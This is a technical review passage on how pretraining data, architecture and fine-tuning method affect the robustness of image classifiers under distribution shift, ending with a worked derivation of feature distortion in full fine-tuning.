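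Results on ImageNet suggest that the benefit of pretraining depends on the kind of shift. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted a baseline to 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet and compared it with 55 existing networks that had been pretrained on various datasets and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some of the pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, whose drawings look nothing like most of ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, whose photographs look just like ImageNet's, the highest effective robustness of any pretrained network was 1.80 points, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs.

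For a cleaner test, they built four artificial shifts, two of each kind. They compared a baseline vision transformer trained from scratch with two pretrained ones, CLIP and AugReg (a transformer pretrained on labelled images), which they fine-tuned in several ways.

| Artificial shift | Kind | Fine-tuning images | Test images | Effective robustness of pretrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | in-support | half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | all have a random tint | close to zero |
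| Class frequencies | in-support | 500 classes rare, 500 common | rare and common classes swapped | close to zero |
| New tint | out-of-support | no tint | all have a random tint | substantial |
| Flip | out-of-support | upright | upside down | substantial |

LP-FT did no better than full fine-tuning on the two in-support shifts, and neither did starting from CLIP's zero-shot head. In one of two exceptions, 90% of the fine-tuning images had the misleading tint, and pretraining helped somewhat. Only a tenth of the images broke the pattern, so the shift was nearly out-of-support, and a pretrained network may learn more from a few counterexamples than one trained from scratch. This could matter for a species that the team has almost always photographed against one background.

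The other exception is a network that starts from CLIP's zero-shot classifier and trains with a very low learning rate or for very few passes. It stays close to that classifier and remains robust even to the misleading tint. But its accuracy is generally lower on both kinds of test image, so a team choosing settings by ID accuracy would not pick it.

Natural shifts are harder to sort because a shifted test set usually contains both familiar and unfamiliar images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from images in the shifted set. Its output gives an estimate of how likely an image is under each distribution:

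$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{shift}}(x)} = \frac{p(\text{ref} \mid x)}{p(\text{shift} \mid x)} \cdot \frac{p(\text{shift})}{p(\text{ref})}.$$

Here "ref" is ImageNet and "shift" is the shifted set. An image counted as out-of-support if this ratio was below 0.2, meaning it was more than five times as likely to come from the shifted set as from ImageNet.

| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Effective robustness of pretrained networks |
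|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | very little on either part |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | much higher on the out-of-support part |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | much higher on the out-of-support part |

The out-of-support drawings are also harder, which leaves more room for improvement. Reweighting the images to make both parts equally difficult reduced the difference on Sketch and R, but it remained large.

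This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the artificial shifts. With only 162 in-support drawings, one network's accuracy has a standard error of up to four points. The procedure also put four-fifths of the V2 photographs in the out-of-support part, although the two parts look alike to a human. The classifier may have picked up some trace of how the images were collected, in which case a ratio below 0.2 does not always mean that an image shows anything new.

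Pretraining can also make extrapolation worse. Cohen-Wang et al. cite an experiment by Salman et al. in which a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to tennis balls in the picture. Tennis balls are an ImageNet class but are irrelevant to CIFAR-10, and they barely affected a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

### Sixty-four photographs against all of CelebA

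If pretraining helps with unfamiliar images but does not correct biases, the fine-tuning set needn't cover everything, but it should not contain misleading patterns. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, by training networks to tell blond hair from other colours. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network can do well by using gender as a clue. They therefore measured accuracy separately for blond and non-blond men and women, and used the lowest of the four as their measure of robustness.

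A CLIP network fine-tuned on all of CelebA was hardly more robust than networks trained on it from scratch. A second training set contained only 64 images, made up of 32 photographs and a copy of each in which an image-editing model had changed the hair to the opposite class. Everything except the hair stayed the same, so no other feature could predict the label. All 64 images showed women. When fine-tuned on this set, the same CLIP network had high overall accuracy and high effective robustness, and it performed better on men than networks trained from scratch did. Networks trained from scratch on such edited images were also robust, but they were much less accurate, even with many more images.

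The result fits the trend-line pattern, in which adding images with the same bias moves a network along its line, while removing the bias can move it above the line. For the camera-trap team, this suggests that a few dozen frames of each common species against varied backgrounds could help more than thousands of extra frames from a camera where the background predicts the species. Sixty-four unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also worked, though less well, so image editing isn't essential.

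There is reason to be cautious about the figure of 64 images, because CLIP started with a zero-shot head for "blond" and "non-blond" and could already do the task to some extent. With 64 images in a batch and 16 passes over the data, training made about 16 small updates, so CLIP may have had some of the robustness before fine-tuning. A task for which CLIP has no useful zero-shot classifier would probably need more images.

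*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) independently supports the negative half of the finding. It compared an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, fine-tuned on CelebA, with a generative classifier, which models what the images of each class look like and then picks the class that best fits a new image. The generative classifier was clearly more robust, even without pretraining. Pretraining on 1.2 million extra labelled images improved the ResNet-50 but closed little of the gap.

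A team facing both problems can combine remedies. On FMoW, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used CLIP pretraining to address the shift to later years and Deep Feature Reweighting to address under-represented regions. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the head, on data in which every region has equal weight. Each remedy gave some effective robustness, and the combination gave the most. The two corrected errors on largely different images, which is good evidence that they address different failures. However, the reweighting step used labelled images from the benchmark's OOD validation set, and the camera-trap team has no equivalent.

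### How the gap changes with the number of labels

Pretraining helps most when labels are scarce, and the COCO experiments give an idea of where the advantage ends. He et al. repeated their comparison on smaller and smaller subsets. On these subsets, they generally tuned the training settings for the pretrained detector and reused them for the one trained from scratch, which favours pretraining.

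| COCO training images | AP, pretrained | AP, from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 1,000 training images, tuning the from-scratch detector's settings raised its score only to 5.4. It fitted those images as well as the pretrained detector did, so the problem was overfitting rather than slow learning.

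The number of images can be a misleading measure of whether a dataset is large enough for training from scratch. On another detection dataset, PASCAL VOC, 15,000 training images were too few, and the from-scratch detector scored 77.6, against 82.7 for the pretrained one. VOC has only 2.3 labelled objects per image, or about 35,000 in all, while 10,000 COCO images contain some 70,000 and 3,500 contain about 25,000. Measured in labelled objects, the point at which training from scratch begins to fail is quite similar for the two datasets. A camera-trap frame usually has a single label, and a species name gives less information than a name plus a box. A team with 1,370 frames is therefore far below the threshold.

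The same pattern appears in other kinds of image when training sets are small. *nnFoundation* (2026) pretrained networks on three-dimensional medical scans and used them to outline structures in new scans. With ten labelled scans, pretraining improved the overlap with the correct outline by an average of 3 points out of 100 across six datasets, and the gains were largest for the smallest training sets. Pretraining also helped when the test scans came from other sites and scanners.

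Longer training doesn't always erase the advantage of pretraining, either. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026), two networks that classify images of single cells reached about 88% from random weights and 91% from pretrained ones, even though they trained longer from random weights.

The most systematic comparison for a handful of images per class is by Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*. They argue that the usual few-shot benchmarks are too easy, because researchers pretrain a network on some classes of a dataset and then test whether it can learn the remaining classes from one, five or ten examples each. The remaining classes share the image style of the pretraining classes, whereas a team with a truly new kind of image has no such collection to pretrain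 on.

The study used eight datasets of handwriting, historical symbols, music notation, medical scans and everyday photographs. It compared no pretraining with pretraining on other classes of the same dataset and pretraining on a different dataset. Same-dataset pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 33.4 points over no pretraining, and different-dataset pretraining raised it by 23.8. The usual benchmarks, which pretrain and test on the same dataset, therefore overstate the benefit by nearly ten points, although pretraining on a different dataset still provides most of the gain.

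Pretraining helped less when networks had to tell apart 20 classes instead of five. In that setting, the average gain from pretraining on a different dataset was only 10 points, and pretraining hurt performance on both sets of everyday photographs. Most of the pretraining sources in those cases were handwriting or music notation, so the result shows the risk of badly matched pretraining data. It is weak evidence about how an ImageNet backbone would perform on wildlife pictures, particularly as the study resized every image to 40 by 40 pixels.

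Further training on the new labelled examples can partly make up for a poorly matched pretraining dataset. After pretraining on a different dataset, it raised accuracy by 3.8 points with one example per class and 10.2 points with ten. After pretraining on the same dataset, it lowered accuracy by 0.5 points with one example per class and raised it by 3.2 points with ten. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues did not test the adapted networks on shifted images, so these results measure only ID accuracy.

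When pretrained and from-scratch networks fall on the same trend line between ID and OOD performance, as on FMoW and CIFAR-10, the OOD gap between them should shrink as more labels close the ID gap. On iWildCam they fall on separate lines, and a pretrained network keeps an advantage on new cameras even with all 129,809 frames.

### Where training from scratch is still reasonable

Training from scratch makes the most sense for a task like COCO, which has tens of thousands of richly labelled images and test images from the same source, when there is enough computing power to train several times as long. The case is stronger still if the task requires precise positions. On COCO, the from-scratch detectors scored up to one point higher than the pretrained ones when the metric required tightly fitting boxes, presumably because ImageNet's labels identify what is in a picture but not where it is.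 According to *Rethinking Training from Scratch for Object Detection* (2021), later work also found that ImageNet pretraining becomes less valuable as the amount of detection data grows. That paper's own compromise is to pretrain the detector on the target dataset itself.

Training from scratch is also worth trying when the only available backbones were pretrained on images that have little in common with the task, or when a backbone carries over a harmful bias like the tennis-ball one. A biased fine-tuning set is a weaker reason to train from scratch. Pretraining won't remove that bias, but it usually still raises accuracy, and the money is better spent on correcting the labelled set.

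This evidence gives the camera-trap team no reason to start from random weights, whether it has 1,370 frames or 129,809. ImageNet weights are free to download, shorten training and improve accuracy on new cameras. If the team doubts a particular backbone, it can hold out a few cameras, train the backbone on the rest from both pretrained and random weights, and compare the two networks on the held-out cameras.

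## How the choice of pretraining data and architecture affects robustness

Hundreds of pretrained backbones are freely available. Any two usually differ in both their pretraining data and their architecture (the kind and arrangement of their layers), so the clearest evidence about the effect of the data comes from experiments that changed only the pretraining images before fine-tuning on iWildCam.

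### Altered versions of ImageNet

Ramanujan and colleagues pretrained networks on altered versions of ImageNet-1K, fine-tuned them on all 129,809 camera-trap frames, and measured macro F1 on old and new cameras. They also pretrained on iNaturalist, which has 579,184 photographs of 5,089 species. For each pretraining dataset, they used several convolutional networks, from the early AlexNet to ResNets and DenseNets, and varied how long they fine-tuned them. They then fitted a trend line to the resulting range of scores for each dataset, where a higher line means greater robustness.

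The number of pretraining images had the largest effect on robustness. With 5,000 ImageNet images, or five per class, the line was about where it is for training from scratch. With 25,000 images, about a fifth the size of the fine-tuning set, the line was clearly higher, and larger subsets raised it further. Subsets of iNaturalist showed the same pattern.

Detailed labels helped too, though less. Ramanujan and colleagues kept the ImageNet images but merged the 1,000 classes into broader ones, such as terriers into dogs and dogs into animals. Merging them into 232 classes reduced robustness slightly. Going down to 85 or 37 reduced it no further, but at 17 it dropped noticeably again. Even with five classes, the pretrained networks were much more robust than those trained from scratch.

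Networks pretrained only on ImageNet's animal classes were about as robust on iWildCam as those pretrained only on its object classes, which is surprising because iWildCam contains only animals. Pretraining on animals gave slightly higher F1 scores. ImageNet has about 400 animal classes and 600 object classes, with roughly 600,000 images in each group. Stray animals in the object photographs probably don't explain the similarity, since only 1.1% of a sample of 20,000 ImageNet pictures had both an animal and an object label.

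Greater diversity at a fixed number of images had no visible effect either. With 60,000 images in total, four times as many classes gave the same line as four times as many images per class, and the result was the same with 300,000. Ramanujan and colleagues also tested 16 broad classes, such as "bird" and "furniture", and found nearly identical lines whether they drew each class's images from 4, 8 or 12 narrower types.

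The source of the pretraining images mattered mainly when they did not look like photographs. Pretraining on iNaturalist gave no more robustness than pretraining on ImageNet, even though iNaturalist consists of wildlife photographs. Computer-generated fractal patterns gave much less robustness than the same number of photographs, though more than no pretraining. Images generated from text by Stable Diffusion worked as well as photographs when there were 150,000 of each, but slightly worse at 1.2 million, perhaps because the generated objects tend to be centred and uncluttered.

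CLIP networks fell on the same line as ImageNet networks after fine-tuning on iWildCam. They were three vision transformers that OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-text pairs and two ResNet-50s trained on 15 million pairs each. Increasing the pretraining set from 5,000 to 1.28 million images raises the line, but a further 300-fold increase does not seem to. The benefit of more data probably levels off, although this is a loose comparison because CLIP's training method also differs.

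Backbones on the same line can still differ in performance. A network further up the line has a higher F1 on both familiar and new cameras, and more detailed pretraining labels tended to raise F1. The pattern may also be specific to camera traps. On DomainNet, which shows the same kinds of object in photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles, pretrained and from-scratch networks fell on the same line for most pairs of styles. The clearest exception was the shift from infographics to sketches, where label detail mattered far more than on iWildCam. There, merging ImageNet's classes into 232 broader ones removed almost all of the robustness gain from pretraining.

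### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP's reputation for robustness comes from a different setting, in which it classifies ImageNet's shifted test sets without fine-tuning. Its accuracy drops by about 6 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, compared with about 12 for most networks trained on ImageNet. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of this robustness: the number of training images, their source, the captions used in training, the text descriptions used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains a network to match each image with its own caption rather than with others.

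Isolating the effect of captions on robustness requires the same images with both captions and class labels. Researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs that came from the photo site Flickr, then trained one network on the captions and another on the labels. On most shifted test sets, the two networks followed roughly the same trend line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Initializing the caption-trained network with the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP raised its accuracy but added no effective robustness.

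They also tried the reverse, keeping YFCC-15M's web photographs and discarding nearly all of the captions. They started from a network pretrained on those photographs with SimCLR, a self-supervised method similar to MoCo, and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the captions. The two had similar effective robustness, and both had more than networks trained on ImageNet.

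The other possible causes had little effect on robustness. In over a hundred trials with different text descriptions, any gain in effective robustness was no larger than the gain from mixing in random guesses, which lowers accuracy and so also shrinks the drop under distribution shift. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet's own images gave little or no effective robustness. To rule out the number of images as a cause, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier findings that networks trained on random subsets stay on the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift. Ramanujan and colleagues later found much the same for CLIP-type networks trained on 10, 50 and 100 million image-text pairs and tested without fine-tuning.

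The evidence that captions are not the direct cause of CLIP's robustness is strong, at least at this scale. Fang and colleagues also claim that CLIP is robust because its images are more diverse, but the evidence for this is weaker because they changed the source of the images without measuring diversity. Some of the apparent advantage may also come from the baseline, since Shi and colleagues showed that YFCC networks look more robust when ImageNet is the only ID test set.

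The source of the pretraining images therefore seems to matter a lot on ImageNet's shifted sets but hardly at all on iWildCam. A likely reason is that web collections contain many drawings and paintings but presumably few infrared frames from forest cameras. Fine-tuning on 129,809 frames may also erase differences visible in a zero-shot test. No experiment has separated these two explanations on iWildCam.

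### Which source gives the most accurate network

Entezari, Wortsman and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning*, trained more than 4,000 networks to compare the accuracy that seven pretraining datasets give on nine new tasks. The comparison is relevant to a team that wants the most accurate network on images like its own, but it does not cover OOD accuracy. In the camera-trap task, for example, the test frames came from the same locations as the training frames.

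The choice of pretraining data made a noticeable difference with only a few labelled images per class, but most of that difference disappeared with a full fine-tuning set. Averaged over the nine tasks, full fine-tuning reached 82.4% with the best source and 79.5% with the worst, while training from scratch reached 65.7%. Even the worst source thus improved on training from scratch by 13.8 percentage points, nearly five times the 2.9-point gap between the best and worst sources.

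Pretraining datasets worked best for tasks they resembled. Reddit images, which include many cats and dogs, worked well for classifying pet breeds. Stock images with captions full of words like "pattern" and "texture" worked well for classifying textures. Wikipedia images, mostly of places and buildings, were usually the worst choice.

Entezari and colleagues also tested, on six of the tasks, how many loosely captioned web images it takes to match pretraining on ImageNet's carefully labeled ones. CLIP-style pretraining on 15 million images from LAION beat supervised ImageNet pretraining on only one task, CIFAR-100. On three more, it took two billion images, which they describe as 2,000 times as much data, to match or beat ImageNet. On the remaining two, general objects and pet breeds, even two billion were not enough. ImageNet has over a hundred classes of dog, which gives it an advantage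 on pets. The figure of 2,000 is only a rough estimate of how much more data is needed, because the network pretrained on two billion images was a vision transformer and the ImageNet one was a ResNet-50.

More data can also do harm. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, looked for ImageNet classes that lower accuracy on a new task. They pretrained 7,540 networks, each on a random half of ImageNet, and adapted them to the task. The influence of a class $C$ on a test image $t$ is then

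$$\text{Infl}[C \to t] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(t) \mid C \text{ included}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(t) \mid C \text{ left out}\right],$$

where $f(t)$ is the probability that the adapted network gives to the correct answer. Random halves work better than removing one class at a time, because dropping a single dog breed changes little while the other breeds remain.

A class with a negative influence makes the model's predictions worse. For example, models often misclassified one CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog as a horse, but did so less often after Jain and colleagues removed the ImageNet class "sorrel horse" from the pretraining data.

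| New task | All of ImageNet | Harmful classes removed | Only related classes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 83.6% | 75.5% |
| Pet breeds | 83.4% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| Car models | 39.6% | 40.6% | 21.7% |
| Food | 56.2% | 56.9% | 39.4% |

Removing harmful classes raised accuracy on ten of eleven tasks, usually by about a point or less. Keeping only the ImageNet classes related to the task usually hurt accuracy. These results come from frozen backbones and are the best over different numbers of removed classes, so they are somewhat optimistic. Jain and colleagues did not test shifted images, so these accuracies can't confirm whether harmful classes also reduce robustness, as the earlier example of ImageNet's tennis balls suggests they might.

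### Why architecture is hard to judge

*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison of architectures under shift. They fine-tuned over 31,000 networks, all starting from public ImageNet weights, and tested them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. The nine architectures included convolutional networks, transformers and three designs built mainly from fully connected layers.

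| Architecture | Type | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | transformer | 10.1% | 36.4% |
| Swin | transformer | 11.1% | 37.1% |
| ViT-B | transformer | 12.4% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 12.4% | 40.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 | convolutional | 12.9% | 40.7% |
| gMLP | fully connected | 14.0% | 41.3% |
| ResMLP | fully connected | 13.4% | 41.3% |
| MLP-Mixer | fully connected | 14.2% | 42.5% |
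| DenseNet-169 | convolutional | 14.5% | 44.3% |

The three transformers have the lowest OOD error. Most of the ranking follows ID error, but ViT-B and ResNet-50 have the same ID error, and ViT-B's error under shift is 2.2 points lower. This gap may be due to the transformer architecture, but it may also be due to ViT-B's pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which gave it many more images to learn from.

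DeiT has almost the same layers as ViT-B and differs mainly in its training recipe, yet its OOD error is 2.0 points lower, with less pretraining data. The recipe may therefore make about as much difference as the choice between a transformer and a ResNet.

Every downloadable backbone comes with its own training recipe, including the optimizer, the number of epochs, the data augmentation, and sometimes the dataset, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of architecture. Training all architectures the same way would not fully solve this problem, because a recipe that suits a ResNet may suit a transformer badly. Transformers generally need more data or stronger augmentation, since their layers assume less about image structure. Tuning a recipe for each architecture is fairer, but the result then depends on how much effort goes into each. Wenzel and colleagues warn that these confounding factors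 prevent a definite conclusion about architecture.

An average over many tasks is also a poor guide to results on any single task. On Camelyon17 and some other tasks, networks with nearly equal ID accuracy again differed widely under shift, and their ranking seemed to vary largely at random from one dataset pair to the next.

Recent results blur the contrast between the two families further. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), a ConvNeXt, which is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, consistently beat a ViT-B/16 after full fine-tuning, especially on larger images. In *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026), fully fine-tuned ConvNeXt networks beat ResNet-50 with either kind of pretraining tested. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved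 Evaluation Protocols* (2026) reports large gaps between backbones with few labelled images. All these results concern accuracy on the new task.

### Whether robustness on ImageNet survives transfer

Some backbones are trained specifically to be robust on ImageNet, and a team might hope that this robustness carries over to its own task. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50, two ResNet-50s trained on artificially altered images, and Swin-T, a transformer of similar size. They adapted each backbone to object detection, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and CIFAR-10. They then added 15 kinds of synthetic corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to the test images and measured what share of its clean score each network lost. Because the corruptions are synthetic, the results are only indirect evidence about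 natural shifts such as a new camera or hospital.

With frozen backbones, much of the robustness carried over. On segmentation, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 49% of its score under noise, while the two robust ResNets lost 18% and 20% and Swin-T lost 14%. After full fine-tuning, Swin-T lost the least on both detection and segmentation. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 became the most robust of the ResNets, so the robust ResNets' special training had no lasting benefit there.

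Yamada and Otani conclude that architecture is a stronger source of lasting robustness than extra robustness training. They argue that fine-tuning can overwrite robustness stored in the weights but cannot change the architecture. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Swin's standard training recipe already alters images heavily, and Yamada and Otani fine-tuned Swin with different settings from the ResNets for detection and segmentation. They also note that they tested only two architectures.

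The same study suggests that a larger network needs more pretraining data to benefit from its size. Larger Swin networks generally lost less performance under corruption, but the largest, with 88 million weights, did worse than the 50-million-weight version when both had only ImageNet-1K pretraining. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, the largest did better on segmentation.

Wenzel and colleagues found that, for natural shifts, a backbone's accuracy on ImageNet's shifted test sets added little to ordinary ImageNet accuracy as a predictor of OOD accuracy on new tasks. A high ImageNet-R score is therefore a weak reason to choose a backbone for camera traps. The best predictor was accuracy on another shifted dataset from the same task, which supports testing candidate backbones on held-out cameras.

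### Attention patterns

If transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, attention might be the cause, since it is the operation that most distinguishes the two. A transformer updates its description of each image patch with a weighted average of information from all the patches. An attention map shows these weights. Researchers often treat clean-looking attention maps as a sign of a good network.

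In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (August 2026), Jesse Ponnock tested whether transferring these patterns also transfers robustness. He trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes in three ways. The first group started from random weights. The second started from the weights of a self-supervised teacher network and was fully fine-tuned. The third also started from random weights but was trained to reproduce the teacher's attention maps while learning its own features. He ran each method with three random seeds and measured robustness as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, averaged over ImageNet-A, R, Sketch and V2.

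| Training | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 84.6–85.0% | 0.417–0.420 |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.0–89.3% | 0.491–0.496 |
| Copied attention, stopped when accuracy levelled off | 82.5–88.0% | 0.437–0.478 |
| Copied attention, full schedule | 87.9–88.5% | 0.485–0.490 |

The copies reproduced the teacher's attention almost perfectly. By a standard measure of the difference between distributions, their attention was 97 times closer to the teacher's than that of the fine-tuned networks, which had started with the teacher's weights. But the copies were at first less robust than the fine-tuned networks, by 0.018 to 0.058, mostly because training had stopped too early. After the full training schedule, the gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.011, although the attention maps had hardly changed. On ImageNet-A alone, the fine-tuned networks stayed 2.5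 to 3.8 points ahead.

Ponnock then changed the attention directly by adding a penalty that made different patches attend to less similar parts of the image. He increased the penalty until the attention pattern had moved by half the original difference between the copied and fine-tuned networks. At equal ID accuracy, robustness changed by no more than one point on average, with no trend as the penalty grew. With three seeds per setting, the uncertainty ranged from ±2.6 to ±7.7 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

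Ponnock interprets the results as consistent with robustness coming from the features rather than the visible attention pattern. The results suggest that it doesn't matter how similar attention is across patches. But they don't show that attention as a whole is irrelevant, because networks that copied it had a clear advantage over those trained from scratch. Even the copy with the lowest ID accuracy, 82.5%, had a higher ratio than the from-scratch networks with about 85%. At this small scale, the teacher's attention maps seem to have helped the copies learn robust features of their own.

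### DINOv2 and DINOv3

DINOv2 and DINOv3, two newer backbones from Meta, show how well self-supervised pretraining can work without captions. *DINOv3* (2025) compares the largest versions of both with EVA-CLIP, an image-text network with 18 billion weights. Each backbone stayed frozen, and only a head was trained on ImageNet-1K.

| Backbone | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
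| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 79.3% | 85.2% | 64.0% | 81.6% | 71.9% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 81.7% | 66.4% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 86.9% | 79.0% |

All three are within about a point of each other on ImageNet, but DINOv3 leads DINOv2 by 10 points on ImageNet-R and nearly 13 on ObjectNet. These gaps are strong evidence that backbones with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy can differ in robustness. They also fit Fang and colleagues' finding that captions are unnecessary. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, however, because DINOv3 is also a much larger network, pretrained on far more images and with several changes to the training method.

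The advantage doesn't extend to every kind of image. In the 2026 comparison on industrial inspection, small ConvNeXt networks trained to imitate DINOv3 performed best on colour photographs after full fine-tuning. On X-ray images, supervised ImageNet pretraining remained better, whether or not the backbone was frozen. In the chest X-ray study, DINOv3 was ahead when all the training labels were correct but fell behind both DINOv2 and ImageNet pretraining when 40% were wrong. A backbone that leads on ImageNet's shifted test sets is therefore a reasonable first candidate for a wildlife team, but less clearly so for a hospital.

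### Backbone or fine-tuning method

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its training distribution, and Ramanujan and colleagues cite such work as showing that data matter more than training method or architecture. But most of these experiments used one fine-tuning method or none, and only a study that varies both the backbone and the fine-tuning method can show which choice matters more.

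*DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) tested how well several sizes of DINOv3 find manipulated regions in images from datasets outside the training collection. It compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small additions to them. With plenty of training data, fully fine-tuned networks had average F1 scores from 0.630 to 0.826, depending on the backbone. The best of them scored only 0.021 below the best LoRA network, so the backbone mattered far more than the fine-tuning method. With scarce training data, performance collapsed under full fine-tuning, which made the choice of method decisive.

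Wenzel and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. Average OOD error differed by 7.9 points between their best and worst architectures. On most tasks, full fine-tuning was better than training only the head when they used all the labelled images, but with ten images per class, training only the head was better on 40% of tasks. A team with few labels therefore can't assume that one method is right, whichever backbone it picks.

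Training time can matter as much as either choice. In Ponnock's experiment, completing its training schedule raised one network's ratio of OOD to ID accuracy by 0.053. Copying attention and fine-tuning differed by at most 0.011 once both had finished training.

The choice of backbone also interacts with the choice of fine-tuning strategy. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* reports that a frozen DINOv3 with seven billion weights consistently did worse on chest X-rays than the best fully fine-tuned base-size networks. On colour photographs of industrial parts and other objects, DINOv3 pretraining had no clear advantage when the backbones were frozen, but a consistent one after full fine-tuning. Both results are for performance on the new task, not under a measured shift, but they show that a ranking of backbones under one fine-tuning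 strategy may not hold under another.

The measured effect of the backbone also depends on which backbones a study includes. Adding an outdated network like AlexNet widens the spread in results but doesn't make the choice between two good modern backbones more important. The claim that data and architecture dominate is therefore most convincing for a team that has many labels and is choosing between a weak backbone and a strong one. A team with 1,370 frames and two strong candidates may gain more from comparing fine-tuning methods.

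## Linear probing or full fine-tuning: why training every layer can hurt under shift

Most teams train every layer of their backbone because full fine-tuning usually gives higher ID accuracy than linear probing. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Kornblith, Shlens and Le in which full fine-tuning outperformed linear probing on all 11 datasets once there were more than about 30 labelled images per class. In their own experiments, however, Kumar and colleagues found that linear probing was often more accurate under a large shift. They explained this reversal with a model simple enough to analyse exactly.

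### Feature distortion

In this model, the backbone is a matrix $B$ that turns an input $x$ of $d$ numbers into $k$ features, and the head $v$ turns the features into one output:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x.$$

The task is to predict a number $y$, and training reduces the squared error by gradient descent. For one training example, the gradients are

$$\nabla_B = 2\,(v^\top Bx - y)\; v\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_v = 2\,(v^\top Bx - y)\; Bx.$$

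If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input $x$, so that $x^\top u = 0$, then multiplying the first gradient by $u$ gives zero. The features $Bu$ of an input along $u$ therefore keep their pretrained values throughout training, while the features of the training inputs change. The head also changes, and because all inputs share it, this affects the output for every input, including $u$.

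Fine-tuning thus fits the head to features that have changed for the training inputs but not for unfamiliar ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Linear probing avoids it because it leaves all features unchanged.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' linear classifier also kept its starting weights in directions absent from the training data, and those unchanged weights made pretraining useful. Here, the weights in such directions also stay unchanged, but the head above them has changed and no longer fits them.

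### A worked example

Suppose each input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the true output is $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. The pretrained backbone computes this as its only feature, so $B = (0.6, 0.8)$, and a head of $v = 1$ gives the correct output for every input. The only training input is $(1, 0)$, with target 0.6.

Linear probing solves $0.6v = 0.6$, which gives $v = 1$ and the correct output of 0.80 on the unfamiliar input $(0, 1)$.

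Full fine-tuning from $v = 0$ changes both $v$ and $B_1$, the first entry of $B$. With very small steps, they follow

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2\,(vB_1 - 0.6)\,B_1, \qquad \frac{dB_1}{dt} = -2\,(vB_1 - 0.6)\,v.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $B_1$ makes the right-hand sides equal. So $v^2$ and $B_1^2$ grow at the same rate, and $v^2 - B_1^2$ keeps its starting value of $-0.36$. Training ends when $vB_1 = 0.6$. Substituting $B_1 = 0.6/v$ gives

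$$v^4 + 0.36\,v^2 - 0.36 = 0,$$

so $v \approx 0.668$ and $B_1 \approx 0.898$. The output on the training input is correct, but on $(0, 1)$ it is $0.668 \times 0.8 \approx 0.53$ instead of 0.80. Because $B_1$ grew, the head could fit the training input without growing all the way to 1, but $B_2$ stayed at 0.8 and needed a head of 1.

Stopping early would not help. The head rises steadily from 0 to 0.668, so the output on $(0, 1)$ is further from 0.80 at every earlier point in training.

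The outcome depends heavily on where the head starts:

| Starting head | Final head | Final $B_1$ | Output on (0, 1); truth 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.000 | −0.600 | −0.80 |
| 0 | 0.668 | 0.898 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.740 | 0.811 | 0.59 |
| 1 (from linear probing) | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.933 | 0.310 | 1.55 |

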